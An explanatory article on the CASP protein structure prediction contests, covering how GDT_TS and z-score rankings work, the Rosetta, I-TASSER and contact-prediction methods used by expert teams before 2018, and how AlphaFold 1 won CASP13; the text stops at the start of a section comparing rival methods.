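# AlphaFold against expert teams at the CASP protein structure contests

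## What CASP tests and how its scores work

CASP, short for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a blind contest. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have sent out the sequences of proteins whose three-dimensional structures experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not yet published. Research groups around the world predict those structures. AlphaFold, a series of AI systems from the company DeepMind, came first in 2018 and won by a much larger margin in 2020.

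The experts whom AlphaFold beat at CASP in 2020 had written much of the field's modelling software, several of their groups had trained their own neural networks, and they ran all of it on large computers. Nobody at CASP predicts a protein by eye, so the result's common description, AI beating human experts, leaves out the experts' tools. This makes CASP a good place to ask whether the people AI beats in science have good tools, and whether that changes what the win means. The answers depend on CASP's scores, some of which are easy to misread.

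### Protein structures and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Living things use twenty common kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue and the order of the links the sequence. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell. A protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms in space, and biologists measure the distances in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Neighbouring residues sit a little under 4 ångströms apart along the chain.

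In the 1970s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein's structure depends on its sequence. A computer should therefore be able to predict the structure from the sequence alone, which is the task at CASP. Intrinsically disordered proteins are exceptions because they have no well-defined shape of their own. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, cite an estimate that roughly 30 per cent of human proteins are of this kind.

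Experimenters have three main ways of measuring a protein's structure. X-ray crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein and infer the structure from the pattern of X-rays it scatters. NMR spectroscopists infer distances between atoms from the magnetic signals of atomic nuclei. Cryo-electron microscopists freeze many copies of the protein in a thin layer of ice and combine the images. Of the 52 experimental structures in the 2020 contest, 42 came from X-ray crystallography, seven from cryo-electron microscopy and three from NMR, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). All three methods have some error, so the structures that CASP treats as correct are imperfect measurements.

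The Protein Data Bank is the public archive where experimenters deposit protein structures. Wuyun, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* that it held about 0.21 million proteins in early 2024, less than 0.1 per cent of the more than 250 million known sequences. Pearce and Zhang put the share at 2 per cent in 2004 and 0.7 per cent in 2010. The share has fallen even though the archive has grown, because reading a sequence is much cheaper than measuring a structure. This gap is the main practical reason to predict structures.

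### Templates and sequence alignments

Predictors also use the archive to find known structures of related proteins, which can serve as starting models, or templates, because proteins with similar sequences tend to have similar structures. The first published prediction worked this way. In 1969 Browne and colleagues modelled alpha-lactalbumin, a cow's milk protein, on the known structure of lysozyme from hen egg white. They aligned the two sequences by hand, built a wire skeleton of the lysozyme and altered it to fit the alpha-lactalbumin sequence.

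How well this works depends mostly on how close the relative is. Pearce and Zhang give rough figures. When the target shares more than half of its residues with the template, the model's backbone can come within about 1 ångström of the true structure. When it shares 30 to 50 per cent, about 85 per cent of the protein's core is typically within 2 to 5 ångströms. Below 30 per cent, called the twilight zone, accuracy drops sharply, partly because software fails to find the right template and partly because it misaligns the sequences.

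The other main source of information is the multiple sequence alignment, or MSA. The predictor collects the sequences of many related proteins, usually from different organisms, and lines them up so that matching positions fall in the same column. The structures of these proteins don't need to be known. Some columns hardly vary, which suggests that the protein cannot tolerate a change there. Pairs of columns that vary together are more useful. If two residues touch in the folded protein and a mutation changes one, a matching change in the other can keep the structure intact. Paired variation is therefore a hint that two residues are close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

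Because the hints are statistical, the older methods needed at least several hundred suitable sequences to read them. For a protein with few known relatives, the signal almost disappeared.

### How the contest stays blind

The organisers depend on experimenters, who send in sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to solve or are holding back. CASP's *Target Submission Form* asks them to publish nothing about the structure until the prediction window closes, including in preprints, conference abstracts and pictures on web pages. An experimenter who is ready to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank can mark it as a CASP target, and the archive then holds it back, currently for eight weeks.

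The assessors who compare the models with experiment also work blind, without knowing which group sent which model (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the overview of the 2018 round). CASP (2026) bars them from entering the part of the contest that they assess.

Blind testing makes CASP results stronger evidence than those of most benchmarks, where the answers have usually been public for years and developers can tune their systems to them, deliberately or not. The blinding hides only the target's own structure. Structures of related proteins may already be in the Protein Data Bank, where anyone can use them, and the difficulty classes described below track this.

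Groups enter CASP as either server groups or human groups. A server group is a fully automatic program that receives the sequence and must return models within 72 hours. Human groups, which CASP also calls human-expert groups, have had about three weeks in most rounds, but the usual window for the 2026 contest is two weeks, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. Either kind of group may submit up to five models per target and designates one as its first.

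The word "human" is a little misleading, because it means only that people may intervene, and the extra time is also useful for longer computation. Kryshtafovych and colleagues noted in 2019 that human input in the three-week stage appeared to be rare by 2018. One laboratory can also enter as several groups. In 2020 Yang Zhang's laboratory appeared in the rankings as Zhang, Zhang-Server and Zhang-TBM, among other names, and David Baker's as both BAKER and BAKER-experimental. The ranking table for that year lists 146 groups.

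### Domains and difficulty classes

A large protein often consists of several parts, called domains, that fold largely on their own. CASP gives most of its scores per domain, because a model can get each domain right but join them at the wrong angle, and a single score for the whole protein would then be poor. The assessors call the pieces they score evaluation units, since they sometimes score two domains as one. In 2020 they turned 68 modelling targets into 96 units. Four of these went only to servers, so the main ranking for that year covers 92.

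In the 2022 round, according to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, the assessors kept domains together if a majority of groups had captured their relative orientation and split them if a majority had not. A group that correctly predicted how domains packed together when most others did not therefore got no credit for it in the per-domain scores. In 2020, a separate assessment of ten multidomain targets covered that skill.

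Each unit also receives a difficulty class, which depends on how much help the Protein Data Bank offers:

- Template-based modelling (TBM): software can find a usable template. CASP divides this class into TBM-easy and TBM-hard.
- FM/TBM: the border cases, with only remote similarity to known structures.
- Free modelling (FM): a search with the target's sequence finds no template at all.

The 2020 ranking covered 92 domains, of which 54 were classed as template-based modeling (TBM) and 38 as free modeling (FM) or FM/TBM, according to *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction*, which describes one of that year's entries.

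An FM label means that nobody could find a match to a known structure from the sequence. The archive may still hold a protein with a similar fold, and a group that predicts which residues touch can sometimes find it by searching with those contacts. *Cryo-EM targets in CASP14* says that the 2020 classes were based on both template availability and how well the predictors did, so the label is not wholly independent of the contest's results. The FM class is still the best available proxy for having no known structure to copy, and predictions in this class were poor for most of CASP's history.

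### GDT_TS and TM-score

The standard score for a single model is GDT_TS, the Global Distance Test total score. To compute it, a program lays the model over the experimental structure and measures how far each residue in the model lies from its true position, using one carbon atom per residue (the alpha carbon, which sits on the backbone). CASP's *Results Table HELP* gives the formula:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

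P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The program searches for the best overlay separately for each cut-off. If 30 per cent of the residues in a model fall within 1 ångström, 60 per cent within 2, 85 per cent within 4 and 95 per cent within 8, the score is (30 + 60 + 85 + 95) / 4 = 67.5.

Biologists also use an average error, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), as an alternative to GDT_TS. RMSD squares the errors, so a few badly placed residues can dominate it. If a model of a 100-residue protein has 95 residues exactly 1 ångström off and a floppy tail of five residues 30 ångströms off, the RMSD for that overlay is about 6.8 ångströms, which suggests a poor model. The GDT_TS is 95, which is closer to how a biologist would judge the model.

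A random model typically has a GDT_TS between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the overall path of the chain is usually right, and above about 75, many of the atomic details are too. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a score of 100 highly unlikely because the experimental structures also contain errors. In 2021 they treated scores above about 90 as competitive with experiment in placing the backbone. A GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an RMSD of roughly 1.5 ångströms, and 80 to roughly 2.5.

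GDT_TS measures only the positions of alpha carbons, so a model can score very well with its side chains (the parts that differ from one amino acid to another) pointing the wrong way. CASP therefore publishes separate side-chain and all-atom scores. It also publishes GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS with cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms.

The other common score is the TM-score, introduced in *Scoring function for automated assessment of protein structure template quality* (2004). It runs from 0 to 1, counts every aligned residue instead of using fixed cut-offs, and adjusts for the length of the protein. Xu and Zhang (2010), in *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?*, found that most pairs of structures scoring above 0.5 share the same fold and most pairs scoring below it do not.

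### How CASP ranks the groups

GDT_TS grades one model of one domain. To rank groups over a whole contest, CASP converts the grades into z-scores, where a z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a result lies above or below the average. CASP's *TS Analysis*, the page that carries the 2020 rankings, sets out the procedure:

1. For each domain, compute a z-score for every group's first model.
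2. Drop the outliers, meaning the models with a z-score below −2.0.
3. Compute the average and standard deviation again without them, and from these a new set of z-scores.
4. Raise any z-score below a floor to the floor. One version of the ranking uses a floor of −2.0 and another a floor of 0.0.

Each group's z-scores over all the domains then add up to its total.

An invented example with five groups and two domains illustrates the steps. With only five groups, no z-score can fall below −2.0, so the example drops outliers below −1.5 instead. The floors are the same as CASP's.

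| Group | Domain 1: GDT_TS | First z-score | New z-score | Domain 2: GDT_TS | z-score | Total, floor −2.0 | Total, floor 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 1.48 | 1.57 | 95 | 1.75 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| B | 64 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 89 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| C | 52 | −0.10 | −0.71 | 87 | −0.25 | −0.96 | 0.00 |
| D | 48 | −0.30 | −1.00 | 86 | −0.50 | −1.50 | 0.00 |
| E | 22 | −1.57 | dropped | 83 | −1.25 | −3.25 | 0.00 |

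On domain 1, the average score is 54 and the standard deviation is 20.3. Group E's model is no better than random, at 1.57 standard deviations below the average, so it is excluded. The z-scores of the other four groups are then recalculated using their own average of 62 and standard deviation of 14. Group C was close to the average when E's low score was included, but it is clearly below the new average. E gets the floor value for the domain. On domain 2, the scores are close together, no group is excluded, and the first z-scores stand.

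A summed z-score measures how far a group is from the other entrants, not how accurate its models are. Suppose five groups each model two domains. Group A beats the runner-up by 20 GDT_TS points on domain 1 and by only 6 on domain 2, yet it earns the higher z-score on domain 2 because the other groups' scores are much closer together there. If every group scored ten points higher on domain 1, all five models would be much better, but no z-score would change. A summed z-score therefore can't show whether the winning model was good enough for a biologist to use. Totals from different contests, such as 2018 and 2020, also aren't comparable, because the field changes. GDT_TS is the score to use for both purposes.

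The choice of floor can change a group's total and rank. With a floor of −2.0, every domain that a group skips counts as −2.0. In 2020, an entry called FOLDYNE submitted a model for only one domain and did well on it, with a z-score of 0.73. Its total was −181.27 with the −2.0 floor and 0.73 with a floor of 0.0. The zero floor also favors groups that take risks, because a wild guess that fails scores no lower than a mediocre model. The entry FEIG-R3 ranked twelfth in 2020 with the zero floor and twentieth with the −2.0 floor, but the first five places were the same under both.

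CASP also publishes rankings that use each group's best model instead of its first, rankings for each difficulty class, and rankings by a formula that the assessors choose, which can combine several scores besides GDT_TS.

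## How expert teams predicted structures up to 2018

Two university laboratories stood out at CASP in the decade before AlphaFold. David Baker's, at the University of Washington, develops Rosetta, and Yang Zhang's, then at the University of Michigan, developed I-TASSER and QUARK. Other competitors often used their software. At CASP12 in 2016, more than 12 groups besides Baker's two relied on Rosetta, according to *Enhancing fragment-based protein structure prediction by customising fragment cardinality*, and at CASP13 in 2018 over 20 groups used it.

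### Rosetta's fragment assembly

A computer can in principle fold a protein by simulating the forces on every atom and the resulting motion until the chain settles. In 1998 Duan and Kollman did this for a piece of the protein villin only 36 residues long. The simulation took two months on a massively parallel supercomputer, and its result was still about 4.5 ångströms off. Pearce and Zhang consider the approach impractical even now for proteins of typical length.

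Rosetta, which Baker's group introduced in 1997, takes a short cut through the Protein Data Bank. A protein may have an overall fold that nobody has seen before, but any short stretch of it probably resembles a stretch of some known structure. Rosetta collects such stretches, called fragments, and searches for a way to join them into a plausible whole:

1. **Choose fragments.** For each position along the chain, the program looks through a library of known structures for pieces three and nine residues long. It prefers pieces with a similar sequence and with the local shape (helix, strand or loop) that other software predicts for the target. The library has held 16,801 structures, and the program typically keeps 25 nine-residue and 200 three-residue pieces per position.
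2. **Swap them in at random.** The chain starts out fully stretched, with each side chain simplified to a single point. The program picks a fragment at random and bends the backbone to match it, which also moves everything further along the chain.
3. **Score each change.** An energy function favours features common in real proteins, such as a compact shape, water-avoiding residues on the inside and strands that pair up into sheets. Rosetta keeps any change that lowers the energy. If a change raises the energy by ΔE, Rosetta keeps it with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where kT plays the part of a temperature.
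4. **Refine.** The program puts the full side chains back and adjusts all the atoms under a more detailed energy function, which covers hydrogen bonds, electrical attraction and contact with water.
5. **Cluster.** Each run ends in a different place, so the program repeats the search thousands of times and groups similar results. A shape that many independent runs reach is more likely to be right than one that turns up once.

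In step 3, kT normally equals 2, according to *Toward a detailed understanding of search trajectories in fragment assembly approaches*. The program accepts a change that raises the energy by 2 about 37 per cent of the time, and one that raises it by 10 less than 1 per cent. Without these occasional increases in energy, the search would get stuck in the first fairly good shape it found. If the program rejects 150 changes in a row, it raises the temperature until it accepts one.

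This work took a large amount of computing for a university laboratory. *Improved de novo Structure Prediction in CASP11* (Ovchinnikov, Kim and colleagues, 2015) describes how Baker's group made its predictions for the 2014 contest using Rosetta@home, a network of volunteers' computers. Each difficult sequence got 12,000 jobs of about four hours, equivalent to roughly five and a half years on one processor, which produced around 71,000 models on average. The server then clustered the 10,000 best-scoring models and took candidates mainly from the largest clusters. Over all of CASP12, it generated more than 32 million models.

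Accurate predictions were mostly of proteins with fewer than 100 residues. The number of possible shapes grows very quickly with length, and a single run of a random search has little chance of getting every region of a long chain right.

### I-TASSER and QUARK

Zhang's laboratory put more weight on templates. A method called threading can sometimes find a related structure even when the target shares too few residues with it for a plain sequence search to work. A threading program compares the target's sequence with features of each known structure, such as which positions are buried and which form helices, because these features change less during evolution than the amino acids do.

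I-TASSER begins by running several threading programs. There are many ways to align two proteins wrongly and only a few to align them correctly, so agreement between the programs is good evidence of a correct match. *I-TASSER server* describes the steps that follow. The pipeline cuts the well-aligned pieces out of several templates and reassembles them by random search, building the missing regions from scratch. The search runs many copies at different temperatures and swaps them, so that a copy stuck at a low temperature can escape. The pipeline then clusters the results and compares the structure at the centre of a large cluster with the Protein Data Bank to find templates that the threading programs missed. It assembles the structure again using these templates as well, then adjusts the individual atoms.

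The second round addressed a long-standing problem. Before CASP7 in 2006, the assessors had concluded that predictors' models were not significantly closer to the true structure than the templates they started from. Pearce and Zhang write that I-TASSER was among the first methods to improve on its templates regularly, and that it consistently ranked as the top server from CASP7 on. Zhang is describing his own program, although the CASP rankings are public.

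QUARK, which Zhang's group first entered at CASP9 in 2010, predicts structures for targets without templates. Like Rosetta, it assembles fragments, but its fragments vary in length up to about 20 residues, and it has 11 kinds of move besides swapping fragments in. If two fragments at different places in the target come from the same known protein, QUARK uses the distance between them in that protein as a hint about their distance in the target. In 2014 the group built QUARK into I-TASSER, and *An overview of comparative modelling and resources dedicated to large-scale modelling* reports that this improved the models overall.

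### From paired mutations to contacts

Fragment assembly needed information about which distant parts of the chain lie close together in the folded protein, and the multiple sequence alignment could provide it. Predictors count two residues as in contact if their beta carbons (the first atom of the side chain) are within 8 ångströms. A complete list of contacts nearly determines the fold. Researchers had been trying since the early 1990s to infer contacts from alignment columns that change together, but with little success.

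CASP scores contact predictions by their precision on the top L/5 contacts, where L is the length of the protein. For a protein of 150 residues, the assessors take the 30 contacts a group is most confident about, counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the sequence, and calculate the share that are real. For many years the best methods had a precision of about 20 per cent or slightly more.

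One reason was indirect coupling. Suppose residue A touches B, and B touches C, but A and C are far apart. A mutation in A favours a change in B, which in turn favours a change in C. A and C then appear to change together in the alignment, and a method that analyses one pair of columns at a time predicts a contact that doesn't exist.

The solution was to fit a single statistical model to all the columns at once. The usual one, a Potts model, gives each possible sequence a probability:

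P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ eᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) )

Here aᵢ is the amino acid in column i, hᵢ describes that column's own preferences, eᵢⱼ describes the direct coupling between columns i and j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the couplings A–B and B–C already account for the link between A and C, the fitted coupling between A and C stays small. Predictors take the pairs with the strongest couplings as likely contacts. Each pair of columns needs 21 × 21 numbers (20 amino acids plus a gap), so a protein of 100 residues, with 4,950 pairs, needs about 2.2 million. This helps explain why the method works much better with large families of related sequences.

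Baker's group added such contacts to Rosetta's energy function at CASP11. The extra term for a predicted contact was

penalty = 3w / (1 + exp(−s(d − c)))

where d is the distance between the two residues in the model, c the cut-off distance, s the slope and w a weight that grows with the strength of the coupling. The penalty is small when the residues are close and levels off at 3w when they are far apart. A false contact therefore costs a fixed amount, and the search can abandon it when it conflicts with the others. The drawback is that a flat penalty doesn't pull distant residues together, so the method needed a great many runs.

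To see what the contacts contributed, Ovchinnikov and colleagues reran 13 free-modelling domains without them. Nine had scored better with contacts, five of them by more than 6 GDT_TS points. The group's most striking result was for T0806, a target with no detectable relative of known structure but with five times as many related sequences as residues. Their model had a GDT_TS of 60.7, against 34.4 for the next-best group, and 223 of its residues matched the experimental structure to within an RMSD of 3 ångströms. No earlier CASP prediction had been nearly as accurate for a protein with no detectable relative of known structure and more than 100 residues.

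### Neural networks before AlphaFold

Contact prediction had used small neural networks since its early days. MetaPSICOV, from David Jones's group at University College London, used a small network to combine the output of several coupling methods, and for a while it outperformed deeper networks. The early deep networks made a prediction for each pair of residues from a narrow window around it, so they could not capture patterns across the whole protein.

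In 2017 Jinbo Xu's group treated the table of all residue pairs as an image in which each pair is a pixel, and applied a type of network that had recently won image recognition contests (Wang, Sun and colleagues, *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*). Their system, RaptorX-Contact, had about 60 hidden layers and predicted all of a protein's contacts together, so it could learn, for instance, that two strands lying side by side leave a characteristic diagonal line of contacts. Most of the leading groups soon adopted the same kind of network.

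The effect on the CASP measure was rapid. The figures are the precision of the best group on the top L/5 contacts in free modelling:

| Contest | Precision | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| CASP11 (2014) | 27% | first use of whole-alignment models |
| CASP12 (2016) | 47% | wide use of those models, some with machine learning |
| CASP13 (2018) | above 70% | deep neural networks |

The CASP11 and CASP12 figures come from Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2018) in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)—Round XII*. Shrestha, Fajardo and colleagues (2019), who assessed the 2018 round, calculated in *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* that the winning precision of 2016 would not have reached the top third in 2018.

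Part of such a gain could come from growing sequence databases, so it helps to compare methods on the same proteins. *Analysis of several key factors influencing deep learning-based inter-residue contact prediction* does this for 108 CASP13 domains. For contacts between residues 12 to 23 positions apart, the deep network MULTICOM-NOVEL reached 64.1 per cent precision on its top L/5 predictions. CCMpred, a pure coupling method, reached 38.3 per cent with sequences from the same alignment pipeline. Most of the gap must therefore come from the network.

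The top L/5 is also a lenient test, since it covers only the predictions a group is surest of, and a folded protein has many more contacts. When Shrestha and colleagues scored the top L contacts on a measure that also penalises missed contacts, the score was only about 24 per cent.

### Free-modelling accuracy from CASP1 to CASP12

Accuracy on targets without templates started very low, rose quickly in the first few contests, and then improved only slowly for many years. Kryshtafovych and colleagues drew trend lines for the best models of each round, and every line before 2018 falls steeply as the targets get harder. Fragment assembly could often find the right fold for short proteins. For targets longer than 100 residues, models almost never scored a GDT_TS above 50, the usual sign of a correct fold.

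CASP11 brought two such successes with the new contact methods. In CASP12, according to Moult and colleagues, the best model scored above 50 for half of the 32 targets longer than 100 residues. Success depended heavily on how many related sequences a target had. In *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12*, Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues (2017) tested how predicted contacts affected structure prediction by giving them to Rosetta for 14 free-modelling targets. GDT_TS rose by up to 26 per cent among the top five structures.

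The field was therefore improving quickly when DeepMind entered it. Comparing AlphaFold 1 with the CASP10 or CASP11 results would overstate its advance, because academic groups had made part of the improvement since those contests.

### What people added by hand

CASP gives human groups more time than servers and lets them use the servers' models. Experts could choose among these models, combine parts of several, move the boundaries between domains, or refine the result. They could also read about the protein to learn, for instance, whether it sits in a membrane or works as a pair, although a group's score doesn't show how much this reading helped and how much the computing did.

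The best record of manual work comes from Baker's laboratory at CASP11. Its staff intervened on only seven free-modelling domains, where they expected a significant gain, and submitted the server's models for everything else:

- On four domains with enough sequences for contact prediction, the manual versions beat the server's. The staff had run more searches and, for T0806, repeatedly recombined the best models.
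- On three others, the staff guessed from templates that the protein formed a complex with copies of itself and modelled it that way. The templates were wrong, and the results were no better than the server's.

The gains on the first four came more from extra computing than from anyone's skill at judging protein shapes. People decided where to use the computer time, and the program did the folding. Jones's group still had better models for two of the four, both membrane proteins.

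On its own, the server came third among all entries in the official free-modelling assessment, which used each group's best of five models. Only two human groups did better, one of them from the server's own laboratory. At CASP12, Baker's human group again submitted the server's models for most targets (Ovchinnikov, Park and colleagues, 2018).

A second comparison comes from WeFold, a project in which competing groups pooled parts of their software. Keasar, McGuffin and colleagues (2018), in *An analysis and evaluation of the WeFold collaborative for protein structure prediction*, compared Zhang's human entry at CASP11 with his two servers on single-domain targets. The servers did better, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the CASP10 refinement contest of 2012, one Japanese laboratory's server, chuo-fams-server, also had a slightly higher median score than its human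 group, chuo-fams (0.444 against 0.409).

Three laboratories are a small sample, and all of them had unusually good servers. A human group with a weak server had more to gain, because it could start from someone else's better model.

People might have helped more with splitting proteins into domains. The assessors divided 19 of the 30 full-length free-modelling targets at CASP11 into 34 domains, and Baker's server placed the boundaries reasonably for only five of these targets. A wrong split can ruin every later step, because the program then folds half a domain as if it were whole. Two years later, Moult and colleagues still called wrong domain definitions the biggest cause of poor models. Two groups told them that better boundaries had significantly improved their results.

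Software was taking over the task of choosing the best model from many candidates. For the CASP12 target T0866, the servers' models ranged from 13 to 73 in GDT_TS, and 97 per cent scored below 50. Two programs that estimate a model's accuracy picked the best one, and three more chose models within 1.5 points of it. Across the contest, the best programs of this type chose models that scored on average about 5 points below the best available.

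Refinement remained hard for everyone. Nugent, Cozzetto and Jones (2014), in *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category*, found that fewer than 22 per cent of submissions improved the backbone of the starting model when measured by the stricter GDT_HA score. The winning group, FEIG, made modest improvements on almost 90 per cent of targets. CASP listed FEIG as a human group, but it refined models by physically simulating the movement of the atoms.

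### Foldit players at CASP

Some CASP competitors folded proteins by hand, in the computer game Foldit. Players pull and twist a protein on the screen, and the game scores the result with Rosetta's energy function. Most players are not biologists. They competed at CASP10 and CASP11 as one large group and as several teams.

In the CASP10 refinement ranking, the FOLDIT entry came 17th of 36 groups, and the player teams Void Crushers and Anthropic Dreams came 18th and 19th. Baker's laboratory, whose software the players used, came 15th. Only the top five groups did better than they would have by submitting the starting model unchanged.

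The players' best models were much better than these ranks suggest. Nugent and colleagues checked whether models for 13 targets were good enough to help a crystallographer interpret the X-ray data. For three targets, the starting model was not good enough but the best refined model was. According to the group numbers, two of these three refined models came from Foldit teams, one from Anthropic Dreams and one from Void Crushers.

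The same pattern appeared at CASP11, where the WeFold project passed the players' models through several programs that filtered, refined and chose among them. For all 22 refinement targets, the players produced at least one model better than the one they had started from. Each of the four pipelines then submitted five models, which included an improved one for only 58 to 71 per cent of targets. On target T0822, the filtering and clustering steps discarded the best models, which Rosetta's energy function had rated poorly, and lost 28.7 GDT_TS points.

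The players made hundreds of thousands of models, so some would be good by luck, and finding those without knowing the answer is difficult. This result therefore doesn't show that the software wasted the players' skill. The players may have had some judgement of their own, since two teams that picked their submissions by hand scored better than more elaborate pipelines that chose from everybody's models, but there were too few targets for a firm conclusion.

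Foldit did not compete at CASP13. A staff member explained why in *Google-owned AI DeepMind wins CASP 13 protein folding competition*, a forum thread that the player Susume opened when the 2018 results came out. The game could not handle proteins of more than about 180 residues, which excluded most targets. Even without that limit, covering all the targets would have meant running about ten puzzles at a time or keeping each one up for only a few days. Keasar and colleagues had found the same limits at CASP11, where the players supplied models for fewer than half of the targets open to human groups.

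Players tried one CASP13 target, T1022s1, as an ordinary puzzle. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that they did not come close to the true structure using server models alone. They found it after the staff gave them a density map, an experimental image of the protein's outline.

### Who the human experts were

The CASP13 organisers wrote that human input "now appears to be rare", but they gave no count to support this impression. The limited evidence from Baker's and Zhang's laboratories is consistent with it. By 2014 the staff of the strongest groups were leaving most targets to their servers, and when they stepped in, they mainly ran the same programs for longer.

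The baseline AlphaFold had to beat in the 2018 and 2020 contests was therefore largely software. Experts had built their knowledge into these programs beforehand by deciding which features of a protein the energy function should reward, how to stop a false contact from spoiling a model, and when to trust a template. Laboratories improved these choices from one contest to the next, using the blind test every two years to find their mistakes.

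A contest with these laboratories compares two ways of building prediction software, and the experts had a head start of more than twenty years. A win is little evidence of how a machine compares with a person looking at a protein on a screen. The Foldit results are the nearest substitute for that comparison.

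## CASP13 in 2018: AlphaFold's first win

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, entered CASP for the first time in 2018 under the group name A7D. Its system, AlphaFold 1, took first place among 98 groups. It was far ahead on proteins without templates, but its lead on the rest was much less clear. David Jones, an experienced researcher in the field whose laboratory at University College London competed in the same round, advised the company.

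### From the alignment to a table of distances

AlphaFold 1 began with the same evidence as its rivals. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes how it built a multiple sequence alignment (MSA) from public databases and fitted a Potts model to it, as coupling programs such as CCMpred already did. CCMpred reduces the link between two columns to a single number. DeepMind gave its neural network that number and the 484 values it is calculated from, so the network could learn which combinations of amino acids mattered. It also received each column's amino-acid preferences and a record of the gaps in the alignment.

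AlphaFold's neural network treats the table of all residue pairs as an image, as Xu's group had done for contact prediction in 2017. It has 220 blocks of several layers each, compared with about 60 layers in Xu's RaptorX-Contact, and 21 million adjustable parameters, according to the review *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*. Many of its layers combine pixels that lie two, four or eight places apart instead of side by side. This technique, called dilation, carries information across a large part of the image in few layers.

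For each pair of residues, AlphaFold 1's network gives 64 probabilities, one for each slice of the distance range from 2 to 22 ångströms, whereas a contact predictor gives only one. DeepMind called the complete table a distogram, short for distance histogram. Most of a pair's probability may fall in a few neighbouring slices, or it may spread over half the range if the network has little information. The spread tends to indicate how accurate the prediction is, since pairs with narrow distributions had the smallest errors.

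DeepMind trained the network on 29,427 domains from the Protein Data Bank. Each training example used a random 64-by-64-residue patch of the pair table and a random half of the aligned sequences. This let one protein supply thousands of different examples and exposed the network to alignments with few sequences. The developers tested networks on 54 free-modelling domains from the earlier CASP11 and CASP12 contests to decide when to stop training and which networks to keep. A training run took about five days on eight graphics processors. The final predictions averaged the outputs of four networks.

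### From distances to a structure

Other groups mostly passed their predicted contacts to a general folding program as hints. DeepMind turned the distogram itself into an energy function, a separate one for each target. For a model in which residues i and j are dᵢⱼ apart, the main term is

V_distance = −Σ [ log P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, MSA) − log P(dᵢⱼ | length) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs. The first probability comes from the distogram. The second comes from a small reference network that DeepMind trained on the same structures without giving it any sequences. It estimates how far apart two residues tend to be in any protein of that length, and subtracting it leaves the part that is specific to this protein.

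Suppose the distogram gives two residues a 0.40 probability of being about 6 ångströms apart, and the reference gives 0.05. A model that places them at that distance adds −ln(0.40/0.05), or about −2.1, to its total. If it places them 15 ångströms apart, where the two probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the pair adds about 0.7 instead. Lower totals are better, so the search tends to bring the two residues together. Beyond 18 ångströms the term is flat, much like the contact penalty that Baker's group had used at CASP11. But every pair has such a term, so a chain of 155 residues has 11,935 of them, far more than any list of contacts.

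DeepMind added two smaller terms. One favours the backbone angles that a second, similar network predicted, and the other, borrowed from Rosetta, stops atoms from overlapping. The three terms have equal weight, since no other weighting worked noticeably better.

Two angles per residue determine the shape of the backbone. Every term in the energy function changes smoothly with these angles, so a program can calculate which way to turn all of them at once to lower the total energy, take a small step and calculate again. This method is called gradient descent, and developers also use it to train neural networks. AlphaFold 1's descent usually settled after a few hundred steps, while fragment assembly needs many thousands of random moves.

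A single run of gradient descent ends at a nearby low point, which may not be the lowest, so DeepMind made 5,000 runs for each chain at CASP13. This was far fewer than Baker's server had made for difficult sequences at CASP11. DeepMind kept a pool of the 20 best results and started 90 per cent of new runs from one of them, after adding 30 degrees of random noise to its angles. Rosetta then added the side chains and refined the structure, which raised the average TM-score by only 0.007.

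To find out which parts mattered, Senior and colleagues removed them one at a time and refolded 377 test domains. The complete system's average TM-score was about 0.64, and it fell to 0.266 without the distance term. Removing the angle term, the reference network or the overlap term made only a slight difference. They also merged the 64 distance slices into fewer, wider ones, and accuracy began to fall only when fewer than six were left. A contact prediction has in effect two slices, so the test supports DeepMind's case that predicting distances is more useful than predicting contacts. It also suggests that the very fine slicing added little.

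DeepMind also folded whole chains, which avoided errors from misplaced domain boundaries. The exception was T0999, a chain of 1,589 residues, which DeepMind's staff split by hand into domains using matches to related proteins.

### The two fragment-based variants

A7D's five submissions per target came from three systems, which Senior, Evans and colleagues (2019) describe in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*. Two of the systems assembled fragments by random search, much as Rosetta does, except that a neural network generated the fragments. One of these two also used a network that DeepMind had trained to estimate a model's GDT_TS. The third system used gradient descent and was not ready when the contest began.

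Before T0975, DeepMind used only the fragment systems. From T0975 on, its first choice was the best gradient-descent model, and its other submissions came from further gradient-descent runs and one of the fragment systems. After the contest, it ran gradient descent on the earlier targets. Gradient descent beat fragment assembly on average in every difficulty class, although DeepMind already knew the correct structures by then.

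Part of the winning score therefore came from a kind of search that Rosetta had used since 1997, guided by better distance predictions. The switch also shows that few people had expected the simple approach to work, since DeepMind's team had tried the more complicated ones first.

### What the rivals already had

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a protein researcher who had entered his own system at CASP13, compared the leading methods in a long blog essay, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He later published a peer-reviewed version, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), without the commentary on academic life. The table draws on both.

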